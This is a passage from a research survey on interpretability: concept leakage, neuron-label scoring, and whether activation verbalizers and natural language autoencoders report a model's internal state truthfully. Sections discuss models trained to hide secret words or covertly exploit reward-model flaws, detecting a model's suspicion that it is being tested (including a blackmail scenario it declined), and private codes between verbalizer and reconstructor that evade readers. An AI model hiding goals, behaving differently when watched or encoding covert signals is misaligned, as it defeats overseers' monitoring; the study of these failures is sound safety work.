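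Some researchers don't want to remove all leakage. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues that concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses nothing else will be inaccurate. On this view, leakage is benign if the extra information stays separate from the part that encodes the concept, so that a user can correct a concept without disturbing the rest. Espinosa Zarlenga tested a bird classifier with 22 labelled concepts and 500 unlabelled numbers. Training also rewarded the classifier for naming the right species when the true concept values replaced its own scores.

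This model named the species correctly 73.31% of the time, against 47.61% for a model without leakage, and its concept scores were almost as accurate as the other model's. The two models also relied on similar concepts. On average, they shared 4.31 of the five most important concepts for each species, while two leak-free models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that many complaints about interpretability are unfalsifiable, because critics rarely define what has been lost.

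The gain of about 26 percentage points, though, depends on numbers that no label describes, so the 22 concepts can't explain it. The defence also works best when a separate part can hold the extra information, and a coordinate that consists of a single number has no such part.

Newer tests try to detect leakage directly. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains each model after shuffling the concept labels among the images. Shuffling preserves the labels' overall statistics but breaks their link to the images, so a model that still predicts the final answer well must be using other information. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, while a "label-free" design leaked strongly through its continuous scores. But a low leakage score doesn't by itself show that a model uses its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one of four designs scored 0.0017 while the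 others scored between 0.05 and 0.11, but only because it predicted directly from the image, bypassing the concepts.

### Scoring a label by prediction

For learned features and neurons, a language model writes the label after the numbers have been computed. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard way to score such labels. GPT-4 reads a neuron's label and a text, then predicts how active the neuron will be on each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Feldhus and Kopf report that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL had labels that scored at least 0.8, while Huang and colleagues report 1,700.

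Even a perfect score can hide a poor label. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". The score uses ten passages, five where the neuron is most active and five chosen at random. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones does is about 0.5%. The mistake will almost never show up. A test that deliberately included 20 sentences with "2000" and 20 with "2001" would expose it at once. The neuron would fire on 20 of the 40 sentences that fit the label, for a precision of 0.5. All 20 sentences on which it fired would fit the label, so recall would be 1. (Movva and colleagues, in their bound for hypotheses, use the two words the other way round, because they treat the feature as the prediction and the label as the truth.)

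Huang and colleagues built such tests for 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fit each label, and the researchers put them into sentences to see whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large corpus for words that made the neuron fire, and asked GPT-3.5 whether these fit the label. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" but not on "Thursday". These labels' original scores didn't predict their results on the new tests (the correlation was −0.1).

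The tests are somewhat harsh because they count any activity above zero as firing, while the labels came from passages where the neuron was most active. Weak activity may have other causes. But a user who assumes the labelled concept is present whenever the value is not zero would make the same errors.

### Detection tests and current scores

Later work mostly replaced predicting exact activity with a simpler yes/no judgment. In a detection test, a language model reads the label and decides whether the feature is active in a given text. In a related test called fuzzing, it decides whether the feature is active on highlighted words. Labelling has also become much cheaper. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 with Llama 3.1 would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

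Scores on these easier tests can be very high. Tigges and colleagues reported 95% accuracy for neuron descriptions on a detection test in 2026, and Park and colleagues' odd-passage test from 2025 is similar. Both tests drew their contrasting passages at random, so they have the same weakness as the ten-passage score. Random passages rarely fit a label without activating the feature, which is when an overly broad label fails. The recent scores therefore don't show whether today's labels would beat the 0.64 and 0.50 from 2023 on constructed tests. Today's labels may well do better, since both the label writers and the dictionaries have improved.

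Feldhus and Kopf also note that the judge is a language model. A high score may therefore partly reflect the judge's skill at guessing from a vague label.

### Random words and untrained models

A useful control is to pair labels with random neurons. When Huang and colleagues did this, a single random neuron gave an F1 score of 0, compared with 0.56 for the neuron the label was written for. (F1 combines precision and recall, with 1 as the maximum.) They then trained probes to predict from 16 neurons at once whether a text fit a label. Probes using neurons chosen for their similar labels reached 0.73, and probes using 16 random neurons reached 0.69. With 16 neurons, choosing by label helped little because the information was spread widely through the layer.

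Random concepts can be useful in the same way. Mahinpei and colleagues defined meaningless concepts by drawing random boundaries through the space of images. Scores for these concepts still captured much of how the images differed, and they captured more as the number of concepts grew. Even yes/no answers carried more information than one might expect. An embedding with thousands of coordinates could therefore do well on a similarity test even if many of its questions were badly answered, just as Stein and Anderka's random numbers did well on news reports.

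Some image classifiers compare a picture with several short texts about each category, such as its name followed by a typical feature written by a language model. Adding these features seemed to improve accuracy. In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) replaced them with random words and strings of characters, and accuracy was about as good on average. Much of the benefit seems to have come from averaging over several varied texts. So a better score from adding descriptions doesn't show that the classifier used their meaning.

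For learned features, the corresponding control is an untrained language model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on models with random weights. Automatically written labels for these features scored about as well as labels for features of trained models. One plausible explanation is that activations in an untrained model still depend on the input word, so a feature can respond to one word and have a label that correctly names it without describing anything the model has learned. A good detection score is therefore evidence about when a feature is active, and researchers need to compare it with scores from an untrained model before treating it as evidence about what training produced.

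### What a written meaning makes possible

Supporters of readable coordinates can reply that people could find all these failures only because the coordinates had written meanings. Benara and colleagues could find the bad question about mathematics research because it had right and wrong answers. They could then reword it, use a better model or delete it. Nobody could do the same for coordinate 412 of an ordinary embedding, because it has no written meaning to check. Mahinpei and colleagues add that leakage can be informative. If probabilities predict an outcome much better than yes/no answers do, the list of concepts probably lacks something relevant, and an expert can look for it.

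This is a good reply, but it only helps users whose coordinates someone has checked. Estimating a question's precision to within about 9 percentage points requires a person to check roughly 100 of its yes answers. That would take nearly a million judgments for the 9,614 questions in Sun and colleagues' embedding, but only 3,500 for the 35 questions in the later brain study, which a small team could finish in a few days.

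## Whether a description reports the vector or the text behind it

Suppose a model reads a sentence about the United States, and a verbalizer describes one of the model's activations with the word "dollar". The model may have recalled the currency while reading. Or the activation may contain only the country's name, and the verbalizer, which is also a language model, may have added "dollar" from its own training. The description would be the same in both cases, but in the second we would learn nothing from it about the model that we couldn't learn from the sentence.

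Sceptics think descriptions often report the text behind the vector. They argue that a verbalizer can do well just by recovering the text a model has read. Its descriptions would be specific and mostly correct, and they would improve with training, but anyone who had the text could learn just as much by giving it to an ordinary language model. The problem is easy to miss because developers usually make the verbalizer from a copy of the target model (the model whose activations it describes), so both encode the same facts.

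Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility directly in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal state but not by prompting the model. This definition excludes the text given to the model and any fact the model would readily output.

### Answering without the activations

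Li and colleagues began with six fact-retrieval tasks that earlier researchers used to evaluate verbalizers. The target model reads a text that mentions a subject, such as a country, and the verbalizer has to name a related fact, such as its currency. They tested Patchscopes and LatentQA, both described earlier. As a baseline, they gave the same language model the text and the question but no activations. The table shows the share of correct answers for Llama 3.1 8B.

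| Fact to name | LatentQA | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| A food's country | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| An athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| An athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| A product's company | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| A star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

With Ministral 8B, the averages were 0.61, 0.27 and 0.68. The scoring also favoured the verbalizers, because an answer had to appear within the first 20 tokens, which penalized the baseline's wordier replies, and because Patchscopes got one attempt per layer and was marked correct if any of them was right.

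These results show that a verbalizer doesn't need privileged information to do well on the tasks. LatentQA may still have read "dollar" from the activations, since doing so would have given it the same score as a model that answered from prior knowledge. On the two athlete tasks, LatentQA did significantly better than the baseline.

A second experiment checked whether activations preserve enough of the text for the sceptics' explanation to work. Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from its activations at layer 15, then gave the rebuilt text to Llama with the question. When the rebuilding model received the activations at every token, Llama again averaged 0.64, so recovering the text can account for LatentQA's whole score.

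Rebuilding the text from a single activation worked less well. The best version averaged about 0.3, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes. Patchscopes fell to about 0.1 when it was limited to the same layer and one attempt. A natural language autoencoder normally takes one activation at a time, so it probably can't recover a long text in full, but it may recover enough to infer the rest.

### When the two models know different things

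If the target model and the verbalizer have both learned that the United States uses the dollar, the word "dollar" in a description could come from either. Li and colleagues therefore invented people and fine-tuned the target model on biographies of them and interviews with them. The verbalizer was never given this material. Each person had a country and five favourites, such as a food and a sport.

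In the first version, these attributes fitted what a person's name would suggest, and LatentQA named the right country 72% of the time. In the second version, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, and LatentQA's accuracy on countries fell to 3%. A verbalizer that read what the target had learned should have been about equally accurate in both versions. With the shuffled data, the verbalizers' answers matched the original attributes more often than the ones the target had learned, so the verbalizers were apparently inferring the answers from the names.

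A third version used invented names and attributes. Both methods scored zero on all six questions, although the target model had learned the answers. This test is especially hard because a verbalizer can't easily write the name of a food it has never encountered.

The reverse test gives stronger evidence. The verbalizer had learned about the invented people and the target hadn't, so a faithful description couldn't contain their attributes. Yet LatentQA gave the right attribute 27% of the time on average, and Patchscopes 37%. When both models had learned such facts, LatentQA was right only 24% of the time. Some of the correct answers were probably guesses among a few possible values, but the values were invented, so the verbalizer must have taken them from its own memory.

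The scores in the other tests may also be low because the activations contained little of the information stored in the target model. Linear probes that Li and colleagues trained to read invented attributes from the target's activations were only 18–38% accurate on new people. The main tests also used only layers 1 to 15 of the models, and some facts may appear only in later layers. The experiments therefore show that these verbalizers add facts of their own, but they don't show how much of the target's information was in the activations.

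Newer methods face the same difficulty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* acknowledges that oracles are hard to evaluate because the text may be recoverable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model given the full input would probably score high on all five tests they used to show that descriptions improve with training. They reasonably use those tests to compare autoencoders with one another, but the scores can't show that a description adds anything to the text.

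### What a reader can miss in a text

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves a limit on what descriptions can add. A model computes its activation from the transcript, and the verbalizer writes its description from the activation. If the transcript settles whether some claim is true, then

I(claim; description) ≤ I(claim; activation) ≤ I(claim; transcript)

where I is mutual information, the measure from the first section. No description can carry more information about such a claim than the transcript does. But the limit concerns what an ideal reader could extract, and a real reader may miss things that are in the text.

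Bazzani and Mossing found cases where this happens. They tested three properties that help a model predict the next word but that developers probably don't train it to report: the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written and the native language of someone writing an English essay. They removed texts that gave the answer away, which left 901 blog posts, 996 book excerpts and 849 essays. Qwen3-8B guessed each property either from the text or from an autoencoder's descriptions of Qwen's activations on the text. They asked in 32 wordings, and Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of them.

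So the text-only baseline, which matched the verbalizers in Li and colleagues' tasks, does worse here. This is probably because Qwen detects an author's period or first language when predicting words but can't make full use of this when asked. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone than Qwen was with the descriptions, so the information is privileged only relative to what Qwen can report. The advantage would probably disappear with a more capable model, as Bazzani and Mossing point out.

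The comparison also favored the descriptions in two ways. Qwen received eight descriptions for each of four to eight positions, which gave it at least 32 attempts to characterize each document. The verbalizer was also first trained on summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which may be better than Qwen at recognizing such things. A stricter baseline would train another copy of Qwen to write the same kind of summary directly from the text, then pool the same number of summaries. If that did equally well, the gain would come from the training rather than the activations.

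### The same text in different models

Recovery of the text is easier to rule out when several models are given the same prompts, as in the secret-word experiment from the first section. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* reports results for twelve models, three for each of four base models, that had learned to hint at "moon", "ship" or "snow" without saying the word. The prompts asked for the secret but contained none of the three words.

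At positions where the text was identical, descriptions contained the model's own secret word 12–25% of the time and another model's at most 2.8% of the time. The verbalizer had no information about which model had which secret, so neither the text nor information already in the verbalizer can explain the difference.

This seems to contradict the zeros for the invented people, because in both cases the target had learned something that the verbalizer hadn't. But these models had learned to steer every conversation around one word, which probably keeps that word prominent in their activations, and it is an ordinary word that the verbalizer can write. A fact about one invented person among many is likely to leave a much weaker trace, so the verbalizer may fall back on what it already knows.

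In another test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a model trained on made-up documents about a University of Oxford study of flaws in reward models, which score answers during training. The model had also learned to exploit those flaws secretly. Descriptions of its activations sometimes named the study, though the data used to train the autoencoder never mentioned it. But the researchers had made the autoencoder from the altered model, so its weights already contained information about the study, and the verbalizer could have supplied the name from them. This may not matter to an auditor who wants to find out what a model has learned, since information stored in the copy is also evidence about the original. But it leaves open whether the model was representing the study when it produced the activation being described.

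### Describing what fine-tuning changed

Secret words are not necessarily privileged, because these models drop hints and a good guesser might work out the word from their answers. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* comes closer to ruling this out. The researchers ran the fine-tuned and original models on the same text, subtracted one activation from the other, and gave the verbalizer the difference:

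Δ = h_fine-tuned − h_original

If the original activation is (3, 4) and fine-tuning moves it to (3, 6), the difference is (0, 2). Subtracting cancels whatever the text contributes equally to both models, so the verbalizer has only the change to describe.

No verbalizer had been trained on such differences, so the researchers first ran the word-analogy tests. One test checked whether the activation for "France", minus the one for "Paris", plus the one for "Rome", produced a description that mentioned Italy. Across about 30,000 combinations, the description named the expected word 80–87% of the time when the activations came from the words themselves. It almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

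A verbalizer might reach "Italy" just by associating it with "Rome". The researchers therefore looked at analogies where descriptions of the third word alone never gave the answer. Descriptions of the combined vector still gave it 77–82% of the time. The combined vectors didn't come from any text, so the verbalizer had no original passage to recover. The result was less robust at later tokens, where only the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, passed both this check and a similar one.

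The researchers then tested 20 secret-word models for each of four base models, using neutral prompts that never mentioned the words. They recovered the word for most of the models. It appeared most reliably in descriptions of tokens before the user's message, such as the markers around the system prompt. A language model's activations depend only on the tokens so far, so neither the user's message nor any hint in the fine-tuned model's answer could have affected the descriptions at these positions.

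The verbalizers often wrote "book", and less often "song", regardless of which word a model was hiding, so they would have appeared to uncover those two secrets even if they couldn't detect them. They wrote most other secret words much more often when describing the model that was hiding the word than when describing other models.

More training helped one of two verbalizers much more than the other. The researchers rewarded the verbalizers for naming the secret words of six models, then tested them on seven other models with different words. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. The rates for other models' words mostly stayed below 2%, so the verbalizer had learned to do more than list common nouns. For Gemma-3-12B, the share naming the right word rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

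Another test compared the descriptions with what could be learned from the models' answers. Three models had been fine-tuned on harmful advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports, and an AI agent had to work out what the fine-tuning had done. On a scale from 1 to 5, its reports averaged 2.67 with the autoencoder's descriptions, and 1.80 when it could instead ask the fine-tuned and original models up to five questions. Five questions is few, and allowing more might have narrowed this gap. An activation oracle reached 3.18, and a combination of simpler methods reached 3.55.

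### Whether a model suspects a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used descriptions to look for a belief that a model doesn't express. A model that recognizes a test for dangerous behaviour may behave better than it would in real use. In one such test, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that the engineer who was going to replace it was having an affair. The model declined to blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

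To measure this more systematically, the researchers had the verbalizer describe the activations at 50 random tokens from each response. A grading model judged whether each description referred to being tested. Two of the researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%. A transcript counted as showing awareness if at least one of its 50 descriptions referred to being tested.

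Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers made three changes that should strengthen or weaken that belief and checked whether the measure moved accordingly.

The researchers first compared test transcripts with real use. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the company's coding assistant, two (4%) counted as aware of being tested, which the researchers took as an approximate noise level. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its response. The rate of stated awareness exceeded 5% only on the blackmail test.

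The second change was steering, using a vector the researchers computed by taking activations on a prompt stating that the model was being tested and subtracting activations on a matched prompt without that statement. On all six evaluations they tried, adding this vector made descriptions mention testing more often and subtracting it made them mention testing less often.

Finally, the researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. For example, an exam question about identifying a chemical compound became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

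A small grader error rate is enough to reach the 5% threshold. With 50 descriptions per transcript, a grader that wrongly flagged one description in a thousand would flag about 5% of transcripts. The noise level is also uncertain, because two cases out of 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%. Both flagged coding transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so the measure can respond to the topic of a text. It can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because few of the 50 tokens were near the relevant remarks.

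Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the measure tracks a model's suspicion, but not how strong the suspicion is. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that the activations may encode only how artificial a prompt looks. This objection applies particularly well to the comparison with real use and to the rewritten prompts, because the prompts look different in both cases.

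Steering is harder to explain this way, since the vector comes from an explicit statement that the model is being tested. But if researchers add a vector that represents testing, it isn't surprising that the verbalizer mentions testing. The drop in these mentions after subtracting the vector is more informative, because it suggests that the unsteered activations already contained something along that direction. That could be suspicion, or a sense of artificiality that the vector also captures.

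The verbalizer itself could also be recognizing the test. Some descriptions named a benchmark, such as SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks. Because the verbalizer is a copy of Opus 4.6, it might identify these tasks from their typical format and supply the name, just as it might supply "dollar" for the United States. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that this is less likely than it would be if someone asked the model afterwards, because a verbalizer receives only one activation and has less to infer from. They call this speculation, and they mainly compare the descriptions with the model's own statements, not with what another reader could infer from the same transcript.

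### What a fair test needs

The most useful control is to keep the text fixed and change the model. If the descriptions then change in the right way, the text can't be the reason. The verbalizer must also lack the information it is supposed to find, or it could answer from its own memory. The secret-word experiments meet both conditions, whereas the six fact-retrieval tasks meet neither.

Li and colleagues propose a related test that uses questions the target and the verbalizer answer differently. If the verbalizer switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations, it is probably reading them. So far, verbalizers barely work across model families. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it got at most 20% right on any of the six tasks. The test therefore needs two copies of the same model, with one fine-tuned or given more recent training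 data so that they differ in what they know.

Studies of whether models can report their own internal states have needed similar controls. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which models learned to predict labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input did as well as the models. When the researchers replaced the labels with ones unrelated to the text's meaning, the models did little better than always guessing the most common label. In another experiment, models had seemed to detect vectors added to their activations. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, and four open models often mistook this for tampering with their activations.

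A comparable control for evaluation awareness would test whether descriptions track the model's belief that it is being tested or only how artificial a prompt looks. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on documents stating that prompts in a certain format are always tests, and another on documents stating that such prompts come from real customers, then give both copies the same prompts in that format. The descriptions should differ between the copies if they track what the model believes, and should be the same if they only track how artificial the prompt looks.

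Even a success on fine-tuned models might not carry over to ordinary ones, because fine-tuning may leave unusually clear traces. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested models without implanted secrets. An AI agent read a transcript and predicted whether a change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour. Access to an autoencoder, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder did not improve its predictions, although all three had helped in earlier tests on models with implanted secrets or habits.

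## Whether accurate reconstruction shows that a description is true

A natural language autoencoder is rewarded only for how well it rebuilds an activation, so the description it generates from that activation can still be false. One might still expect descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction to tend to be true, because a false description should usually lead the reconstructor to the wrong vector.

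### The developers' evidence

Descriptions become more informative as reconstruction improves, though some of the gains were small. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether the reconstructor depends on what a description means. Rewording a description, translating it into French or shuffling its paragraphs lowered the variance explained only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. The variance explained should have fallen much more if the verbalizer had been passing information through odd word choices or paragraph order.

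Two other rewrites did lower the variance explained substantially. One cut the description to two or three sentences, and the other removed claims that contradicted each other. The researchers point out that both rewrites remove information, so some loss is expected. But at least one of two contradictory claims must be false, so the second result suggests that some false claims were improving the reconstruction.

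The researchers ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary text to find out how many claims in its descriptions were true. A smaller Claude model split each description into claims and compared them with the text. Roughly 64% of claims about themes were accurate, compared with 28% of claims that named an entity and 24% of claims that gave a specific detail, such as a quotation. The false claims were usually still on the right subject.

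The most direct evidence that reconstruction favours truth comes from deleting claims one at a time. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated false one. Both differences were noisy, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim. They also note that the share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, though it might be expected to fall if true claims help reconstruction more.

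### Picking out a vector without describing it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026), Šekrst and Geld distinguish identifying an activation from characterizing it. A sentence identifies an activation if it gives enough information to pick it out from others, and characterizes it if it states what the activation does in the model. Reconstruction needs only identification, much as the police can find someone from a description of their shirt without learning what that person did.

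The main example is a description with two parts. The first part is that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector, in which case deleting the second would leave the score unchanged. Replacing the second part with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words moved the rebuilt vector. The score could even go up.

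Šekrst and Geld think this also explains the deletion test. False claims about the right subject helped more than unrelated ones, whereas all false claims should be equally useless if the score measured truth. The result would make sense if claims help by moving the reconstructor closer to the right vector, with true claims moving it closest on average. The test also covered only claims about the input text, and not claims about what the model was doing, which are usually the ones an auditor cares about.

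This argument shows that a high-scoring description can be false, but not how often this happens. A true statement about a text may often be the easiest way to identify its activation, so we need experiments to find out how often high-scoring descriptions are false.

### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, audited individual claims from a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The audit uses a normalized reconstruction score,

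score = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

where h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one. The floor is the average cosine between rebuilt activations and originals they don't belong to, so a score of 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. If mismatched pairs had an average cosine of 0.2, a cosine of 0.84 would give a score of (0.84 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.8. For this autoencoder the floor was −0.001, so its average score of 0.84 is practically the cosine itself. (This is a different scale from variance explained, which would be roughly 0.84², or 0.71, if the rebuilt vectors had the best possible length.)

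A language model replaced each specific claim in a description, one at a time, with a false alternative and left the rest unchanged. Dingeto calls a claim grounded if the change lowers the score by more than a set threshold. Of 1,517 claims about web texts, 4.2% were grounded with a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% (about 32 claims) with 0.05, and 1.6% with 0.10. This test requires precise edits. The first language model Dingeto tried often rewrote the surrounding text as well, which made about seven times as many claims look grounded.

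The 2% figure is a lower bound because the test isn't very sensitive. In a control experiment, when the activation definitely encoded a topic, the reconstruction score detected it only 28% of the time. If the audit missed grounded claims at the same rate, their true share would be about 7.5%, which is still small.

Dingeto also changed whole descriptions to see what the score depends on:

| Change to the description | Share of the score that remained |
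|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Hide function words, such as "the" and "of" | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Shuffle the words | 37% |
| Hide content words | 4% |

The score therefore seems to depend on the general meaning of a description and very little on any one detail. At a single token, probes recovered the general subject about three times as well as specific facts. The activation may therefore not contain most of the details that the verbalizer supplies, which could explain why so many of them are wrong.

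*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* (2026) seems at first to contradict this. In tests on Qwen 3.6-27B, about 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in descriptions had no support in the text. Yet replacing all of them with others of the same kind reduced explained variance by 0.219, while rewriting the topics and style reduced it by only 0.072. In one description, the replacements changed "Bing Maps" to "Stripe Payment" and "Redmond" to "Austin".

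The two results are compatible if names help mainly by indicating a subject. When only one name changes, the others still show that the text is about mapping software, but when all of them change, they indicate a different subject. A false name from the same field would then be nearly as useful as the true one, as Šekrst and Geld's argument implies.

### False words that work as a code

The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they can also learn to use a false word as a signal for something else. To look for such private codes, Dingeto trained small models on stories made from a template, so it was certain whether each claim was true or false. Each story names a person, a place and an object before the point where Dingeto takes the activation. An activity and a found item come later, so the activation can't contain them.

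In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later juggles and finds a bead. The table gives the words two verbalizers wrote for this story. Each number in brackets is how much the score fell when Dingeto changed that word.

| | Truth | Ordinary target model | Target model trained to be readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Mia | Mia (0.01) | Mia (0.33) |
| Place | forest | market (0.10) | forest (0.32) |
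| Object | compass | mirror (0.11) | compass (0.33) |
| Activity | juggle | paint (0.14) | juggle (0.00) |
| Found item | bead | shell (0.00) | acorn (0.00) |

The description of the ordinary model's activation scored 0.94, although four of its five claims were false. The reconstruction depended on "market", "mirror" and "paint", and hardly at all on the one true word. "Paint" can't be a distorted report of the activity, because Mia hadn't done anything yet, so it must have carried some other information about the activation.

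Codes like these appeared in all five runs with ordinary target models. To confirm that the codes were private, Dingeto gave the descriptions to a second reconstructor that had never trained on this verbalizer's output. For the kinds of word that carried codes, the grounded share fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop wasn't just the result of a generally worse reconstructor.

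The developers' paraphrase test might not detect such a code. A paraphrase of "at the market" still puts Mia in the wrong place, and the original reconstructor may still decode it. The test is better at ruling out codes that depend on exact phrasing. But private codes are by definition false claims that the reconstruction depends on, and the Qwen audit found few specific claims, true or false, that mattered to the reconstruction. The template stories also allow at most 20 words for each blank, which probably makes a code easier to establish than in free text.

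### Training the target model to be readable

Two attempts to make the Qwen verbalizer's claims more grounded failed. Both raised the measure that Dingeto was training on, apparently because the verbalizer rearranged its sentences, but the claim-by-claim audit showed no improvement. Dingeto's remedy, called RECAP, changes the target model instead. While the model trains, small linear predictors try to read chosen facts from its activations, such as which place a story mentions. The model then minimizes

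total loss = language-modelling loss + w × predictors' loss

where w sets how much the predictors count. This gives the model a reason to keep the chosen facts easy to read.

In the template stories, new verbalizers stated the chosen facts correctly nearly every time, and no private codes appeared. The right-hand column of the table shows an example. Its "juggle" is a lucky guess, which is why changing it had no effect. The model's prediction loss rose by 0.001 nats, which means it gave the correct next token about 0.1% less probability on average.

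The results were weaker for Pythia-160M, a small open model trained on ordinary text. Keeping 64 chosen words readable raised the loss by 0.010 nats, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but keeping 512 words readable raised it by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, meaning the model gave the actual next token 13–18% less probability on average. With 64 words, 44% of the words that a new verbalizer stated had occurred in the recent text, compared with 6% for an ordinary version of the model. When a probe found as many of the words as the verbalizer did, about 80% of the words it reported were correct. So the activations contained the information, but the verbalizer's prose lost much of it.

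RECAP also requires using the predictors throughout training. When training continued without them, most of the added readability disappeared within 250 steps, although using them at every tenth step preserved much of it. The larger drawback is that someone has to choose the content in advance, as with a list of yes/no questions, so RECAP can't help with anything that person leaves out.

### Starting from false descriptions

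In a more extreme test, the experimenters who planted Carthage in Claude's summaries told Claude to identify the important features of each text as usual, but to write something related and entirely false instead. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. The experimenters warm-started an autoencoder on these summaries and then trained it normally. Claude Opus 4.8 later judged the autoencoder's claims about 1,000 new texts.

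| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Here, a claim counts as plausible if it is true of the text, because nobody knows which claims are true of the model's processing. One finished autoencoder made about eleven times as many plausible claims as the other, but you couldn't tell which from the variance explained alone. Further training also made the normal autoencoder's claims less accurate, although its reconstructions improved.

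The experimenters suggest two explanations. One is that a few true elements account for most of the reconstruction accuracy. Even when Claude was lying about everything else, it nearly always quoted the end of the text correctly, and an activation depends heavily on the latest token. *Some observations about NLA explanations* describes a test that removed paragraphs from descriptions to see which ones matter. The last paragraph, about the final token, was by far the most important.

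The other explanation is that the false claims follow a pattern. If Claude tends to invent fishing villages for texts about crafts, a reconstructor can learn to infer crafts from a mention of a fishing village. This would resemble one of Dingeto's private codes, except that it would start from Claude's habits. Both explanations could be right, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

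In a quick follow-up, one of the experimenters trained an autoencoder to quote the last 64 tokens of the text instead of summarizing it. It was bad at quoting and invented passages. For a text about paleo recipes, it wrote about a paleo cookbook and got the last token right. Its variance explained rose from 0.19 after the warm start to 0.67 by the end, the same as a normal autoencoder trained for comparison.

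These experiments used one fairly small, dated model and 20,000 documents, compared with 100,000 in the developers' setup. Even the normal version was much less accurate than the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, so the results may not carry over to the largest models. But the Opus autoencoder explained less of the variance (0.61) despite being more accurate, so comparing the models gives no more reason to treat variance explained as a measure of truth. The accuracy figures come from different texts and judges, so this comparison is rough.

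### More informative and less accurate

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the usefulness and accuracy of descriptions separately while training autoencoders for three open models. One judge model answered questions using only the description, and another compared the description's claims with the text.

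To check that a description conveyed more than the topic, the researchers compared it with the description of a very similar text that gave a different answer to the same question. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" give different answers to "Who lent the book?" After the warm start, the judge assigned the correct answer roughly two to three times as much probability with the right description as with the wrong one. Within a few hundred training steps, the ratio had risen to between three and eleven.

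Over the same training, the descriptions contained a growing share of unsupported claims and more writing defects. An index combining the two had correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 with variance explained. In four autoencoders that Anthropic had released, 76–93% of claims were unsupported, meaning that the text neither stated nor implied them, though they were not necessarily false. A description can therefore help a reader answer questions even when most of its claims are unsupported.

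These results fit the fall from 21% to 7.6% in the experiment with normal summaries, but not the flat rate the developers found for Claude. The Claude models are more capable, and the studies used different judges, so it isn't clear whether the difference is real.

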